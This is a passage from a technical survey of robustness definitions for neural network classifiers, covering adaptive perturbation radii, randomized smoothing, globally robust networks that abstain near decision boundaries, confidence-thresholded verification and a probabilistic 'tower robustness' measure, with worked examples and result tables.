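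Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, vary the radius from 4 to 12 steps according to the network's confidence in the correct label. With their settings, roughly the eight images with the lowest confidence in each batch of 128 get 4 steps, the eight with the highest get 12, and the rest keep the usual 8. The network withstood a standard attack on 59.3% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 55.4% for the method they built on. In a separate test, lowering the radius to 4 steps for only the 1/32 of each batch with the lowest confidence raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points and robust accuracy by about 0.4.

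Low confidence may mean that an image is close to another class, but it may also mean that the network has not yet learned to classify an obvious image. These radii depend on the network's decision boundary, which moves during training. They are useful for training but would make a poor specification, because the requirement could be weaker wherever the network is unsure. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) has a related difficulty. It notes that researchers have chosen the radius for each dataset arbitrarily, and proposes using the radius at which attacks reduce a model's accuracy by a chosen share. This makes datasets comparable in difficulty, but it does not show whether the true label stays the same within that radius.

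An attacker can move inputs just as far near a class boundary as anywhere else. In the four-point example, the ideal classifier has an adaptive loss of 0, but an attacker who can move inputs by 0.3 can change the classifier's label for both points on the left, which are half of all inputs. The new label is correct if the true label has also changed, but if the attacker has only added noise that people would ignore, it is an error that the adaptive loss doesn't count. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by testing every image at a radius of 8 steps, whatever radius it had in training.

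Certificates can also adapt while the test stays fixed. In randomized smoothing, a program adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p, the label is safe within an ℓ2 distance of

σ × z(p),

where z(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. With p = 90%, z is 1.28, so the certified distance is 0.32 for σ = 0.25 and 1.28 for σ = 1. But more noise also makes images harder to recognise, which lowers p. No single σ works well for both small and large distances.

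*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore chooses σ separately for each input. The paper proves that the certificate remains valid as long as σ is constant throughout the certified region. A second smoothed classifier selects σ and certifies a distance within which that choice stays the same. The final certified distance is the smaller of this distance and the one certified by the main classifier. In relative terms, the method certified 15.6% more CIFAR-10 images than earlier adaptive methods at a distance of 0.5 and 20% more at 0.75. It required about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. Because the paper reports results at fixed distances, an engineer who knows the attacker's budget can still look up how many images are certified at that distance.

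## Requirements that exempt inputs near the decision boundary

Adaptive radii, like fixed ones, protect only the surroundings of examples that someone has already collected. In use, a classifier mostly receives new inputs, so a developer might demand robustness at every possible input. This is global robustness:

F(x) = F(x′) for all inputs x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

Only a classifier that ignores its input can fully meet this requirement, so researchers have exempted inputs near the decision boundary. They either let the classifier decline to answer or apply the requirement only to confident answers.

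### Why global robustness forces a single label

If ε is 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, an image of a 3 can be blended into an image of an 8 in ten equal steps that each stay within ε, because no pixel differs by more than 1 between the two images. Global robustness requires each blend to have the same label as the one before it, so the 8 must be labeled 3. A smaller ε only makes the chain longer, with 1,000 steps when ε is 0.001.

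The same happens on any connected set, meaning a set that does not split into parts with a gap between them. From an input x, steps of at most ε can reach other inputs in the set. Any input they could not reach would have to be more than ε from every input they could, since otherwise one more step would reach it. A connected set has no such gap, so the steps reach every input, and all of them share the label of x.

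The chain breaks if the requirement covers only the data manifold and the classes on it are more than ε apart, because the blends between a 3 and an 8 are then off the manifold. For images, that manifold is unknown. The chain can also break in tables of personal data, where some features are categories that cannot change gradually. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier verifiers that compare only people in the same categories. A classifier can then pass only if changing the continuous features alone never changes its label, which is far too strict for robustness.

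### Declining to answer

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an output ⊥, which means that the classifier abstains. Their definition requires that

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies F(x) = F(x′), or F(x) = ⊥, or F(x′) = ⊥.

The chain from the 3 to the 8 can now change label by passing through abstentions. No step can go directly from one label to another, so a band of abstentions at least ε wide separates any two regions with different labels.

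To build such a classifier, engineers need a limit K_i on how fast each score f_i can change with the input. If class j has the highest score at x, the abstention output gets the score

max over i ≠ j of f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j) × ε.

The network's output now shows whether the earlier Lipschitz guarantee holds. If class j still has the highest score, no change of size ε can alter the label, and the network outputs j; otherwise it abstains.

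A network built this way with ε/2 is globally robust at ε. If x and x′ are at most ε apart, their midpoint is within ε/2 of each. So if the network abstains on neither x nor x′, all three points have the same label.

Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, compared with over ten hours for randomized smoothing. During training, they count abstention as an error on every example, which encourages small K values. The table gives their results for ℓ2 distances, in percent. The last column is ordinary accuracy minus certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network would have labelled correctly but abstained on.

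| Dataset and certified distance | Correct | Correct under attack | Correct and certified | Correct but declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 3.3 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 97.0 | 81.9 | 62.8 | 34.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.14 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 | 18.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 0.14 | 35.5 | 32.3 | 22.4 | 13.1 |

Leino and colleagues write that, ideally, a network would abstain only on inputs off the data manifold. On MNIST, with a perturbation radius of 1.58, their network abstained on 34.2% of the real test images despite having the right label for them. For 15.1% of the test images, abstaining was justified because an attack found an error nearby. For the other 19.1%, either the attack missed an error or the Lipschitz bounds (K) were larger than necessary.

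The program that computes K is the faulty certificate program mentioned earlier. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language that lets a verifier check a program against its specification. The replacement certified 95.74% of MNIST test images at a distance of 0.3, only 0.02 percentage points fewer than the original program on the same network. But the proof restricts the networks to a simple design, and on CIFAR-10 only 36% of images were both correctly classified and certified at a distance of 0.14.

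### Requiring stability only of confident answers

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues keep the classifier as it is and narrow the requirement. Let conf(x) be the highest probability that the network gives any class at x. For a threshold κ, they require that

conf(x) > κ and |x_i − x′_i| ≤ ε_i for every feature i imply F(x) = F(x′).

They expect a good network to be unsure near its decision boundary, so the threshold should exempt the inputs that cause the chain problem.

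One way to check the requirement is to join two copies of the network and use the solver Marabou to search for two nearby inputs that get different labels, with confidence above κ on the first. If no such pair exists, the requirement holds. Marabou can't handle softmax, so the check uses a piecewise-linear approximation instead. With three classes, the approximated confidence can be off by 0.17. The error formula gives 0.5 for ten classes, which is too large for classifying digits.

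They tested networks of up to 50 neurons on four datasets of personal records. For German Credit, which divides 1,000 loan applicants into good and bad risks, Marabou found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. It proved robustness above 0.5 for the other three networks, which predict income, bar exam results and reoffending.

The German Credit result may be vacuous. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues state that it holds for all input distances. If so, it holds even at a distance so large that every two applicants count as close. One applicant with a confidence above 75% would then force the same label on everyone. But the counterexamples at lower thresholds show that the network uses both labels, so no applicant can have a confidence above 75%, and the requirement applies to no one.

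The results at 0.5 raise a similar question, because when there are only two classes, the winning one always has more than 50%, except in an exact tie. A threshold of 0.5 therefore exempts almost nothing. By the same chain argument, a two-class network that passes at 0.5 must, ties aside, give every input in a connected set the same label.

Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence can meet the requirement trivially, but reply that an accurate network should not have low confidence. This is reasonable for the bar exam network, which is 94% accurate. The German Credit network is only 71% accurate, so low confidence is appropriate there, but that does not make the guarantee more useful.

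Developers can test whether a guarantee is empty because no valid input reaches the confidence it requires. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) finds the lowest confidence threshold at which a network is robust, then checks whether any valid input reaches it. On the income data, none did when an attacker could flip four or five bits in each encoded numerical feature. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) also computes a lowest threshold, with upper and lower limits available at any time. Estimates based on sampled inputs were too low by a factor of three.

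### A digit scored 51% to 49%

Suppose a network scores an ambiguous digit 0.51 for 7 and 0.49 for 9, and no score changes by more than 2 per unit of distance. For global robustness at ε = 0.02, the abstaining network uses half that distance, 0.01, to calculate its abstention score. This gives 0.49 + (2 + 2) × 0.01 = 0.53, which is higher than 0.51, so the network abstains. For a clear 7 scored 0.85 to 0.15, the abstention score is only 0.19, so the network outputs 7.

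Under the confidence condition with a threshold of 80%, the network labels the doubtful digit "7" too. If a small change moves the scores to 49% for 7 and 51% for 9, the label flips, but the requirement allows it because neither image is above the threshold. The requirement also allows a small change that raises the score for 7 to 91%, because the label stays the same. But a small change that produces a 9 with 91% confidence violates the requirement, because the altered image is above the threshold and the nearby original has a different label.

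In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) consider this too strict and propose a symmetric version, which applies only if the network's confidence on both inputs is above the threshold. In their example, a network classifies an image as a dog with 95% confidence and, after a few pixels are changed, as a cat with 60% confidence. Operators who reject every answer below 80% confidence will never act on the cat classification.

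If the operators treat those rejections as abstentions, the symmetric version matches the definition with ⊥. The two approaches then differ only in which inputs they decline. Leino et al.'s classifier declines an input when the top score's lead is small relative to how fast the scores can change, so the guarantee holds by construction. A fixed confidence threshold doesn't account for that rate of change, so a verifier has to prove that regions with different confident labels are far enough apart.

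### Proofs for larger networks in 2026

TwoSafe, the verifier that the 2026 paper introduces, handles networks with up to 500 neurons. It describes each pair of inputs by what they share and how they differ. For a feature between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.1, it writes the pair as

0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c each lie between −1 and 1. Changing a moves both inputs across the range together, while b and c can separate them by at most 0.1. TwoSafe carries these expressions through the network along with a separate bound on their difference. This is much tighter than computing a range for each input and comparing the ranges. If the result is inconclusive, the program splits the problem and tries again.

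The table gives the lowest threshold tested at which TwoSafe proved robustness within two hours.

| Network | ε | One input confident | Both confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classification, 80 neurons | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 neurons | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition, 500 neurons | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition, 500 neurons | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

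The symmetric version allowed proofs at lower thresholds for three of the four rows. At ε = 0.01, TwoSafe also found a counterexample to the symmetric version for activity recognition at a threshold of 0.6. The distances are still short. Each of that network's 561 sensor values runs from −1 to 1, so a change of 0.01 is half a percent of the range. A proof at a threshold of 0.99 also covers few real inputs if the network rarely classifies them with more than 99% confidence.

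Standard robustness limits how far a score may move. Applying that limit to every pair of inputs in a region also avoids the chain problem. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for verifying this property. On 817 problems, including some on networks for digits, photographs and traffic signs, the method solved more cases than methods that split the problem on individual neurons.

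A limit δ on the change per step still lets the output vary, because small changes can add up along the chain, but it does constrain an accurate network. The closest MNIST training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart, which is eight steps at ε = 0.1. If the network has 90% confidence in each digit's true class, the score for the first digit's class must fall by at least 0.8 over those steps, so δ must be at least 0.1. The version limited to balls around training examples imposes no such minimum, because the balls of radius 0.1 around these two digits do not meet.

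### What the exemptions assume about the data

For any ε, a classifier can satisfy the definition with abstention without making a mistake, which is not always possible under the standard requirement. It can do this by abstaining within ε/2 of the true class boundary and giving the true label everywhere else. Any two inputs that it labels differently are then more than ε apart, because the straight line between them crosses the boundary at a point more than ε/2 from each.

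The drawback is that this classifier declines to label some inputs, and the share it declines is the margin rate at ε/2. In the earlier example of inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, that share is 10% for ε = 0.1. It is therefore small for data with few inputs near a true class boundary, but large for loan applicants or blurred digits, many of which lie near one.

Scoring networks by certified accuracy reintroduces the label invariance requirement, because this metric counts every abstention on a test image as a failure, even if the image lies right beside a true class boundary. Training for that score then rewards the network for keeping one label throughout the ball around each image.

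The confidence condition assumes that the network has low confidence where the true label is in doubt. Its confidence falls at its own decision boundary, but that boundary may be in the wrong place, and the low-confidence band around it may be very thin. Salvatore and colleagues found that tiny changes to an input can make an ordinary image network over 90% confident in a new class, so such a network would fail the condition at almost any useful ε.

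Like standard robustness, the confidence condition depends on the scale of the scores. Consider a network with one input x that gives class A the score x and class B the score 0. Its confidence exceeds 75% when x is above 1.10 or below −1.10, so the confident regions are 2.2 apart and the network satisfies the symmetric version at ε = 1.5. Multiplying both scores by 10 changes no label, but it shrinks the gap to 0.22, and the network fails. If x runs from −5 to 5, dividing the original scores by 10 limits confidence to 62%, so the network passes even though no input is protected. Rescaling the scores doesn't affect the abstaining network, because K scales with them.

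Like Lipschitz certificates, both definitions allow a network to misclassify inputs with high confidence. A network that satisfies either definition will still satisfy it if its labels for cats and dogs are swapped. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require the true label when the network is used, which no current method can supply.

A proof that covers every input in a range does not need training examples to represent the data manifold. But the classifier must then also be stable on combinations of sensor readings that no person could produce, and the proof fails if even one of those combinations is a counterexample.

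### Robustness as a probability

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, exempt no inputs and instead count how often the classifier is right. They define tower robustness as

P(h(x′) = y),

where h is the classifier, x is a random input with label y, and x′ is a random point within ε of x. "Global" here refers to the whole data distribution, not to every possible input. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of every ball scores 99%, whereas the usual worst-case score would be 0.

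To estimate it, they draw random neighbours of each test image and use an exact statistical test to decide whether the share of errors is at most κ. If a share p of images passes and the test has an error rate of α, tower robustness is at least

(1 − κ)(p − α) / (1 + α).

A sign error in the derivation makes this lower bound smaller than necessary, since the denominator should be 1 − α. With the default of 0.1 for both κ and α, the bound cannot exceed 74% even if every image passes. The best of six CIFAR-10 networks reached a lower bound above 90.6%, which must therefore have been computed with smaller values. An adversarially trained network came second, at slightly over 80%.

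This score penalizes label changes near a boundary less than the usual one does, but it still treats the original label as correct throughout the ball. In the number line example with ε at 0.4, the true labelling gives one eighth of the ball around 0 a different label from 0 itself, so it scores 93.75%, while the less accurate classifier that switches at 0.5 scores 100%. The score is therefore accuracy-conflicting, though by a much smaller margin than the usual score, which gives the true labelling 50%.

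Contradictions also become less severe. At ε = 0.6, where the standard requirement is contradictory, a classifier can still achieve up to 91.7% tower robustness. That suits a developer worried about random sensor noise, but not one facing an attacker who searches for the remaining errors.
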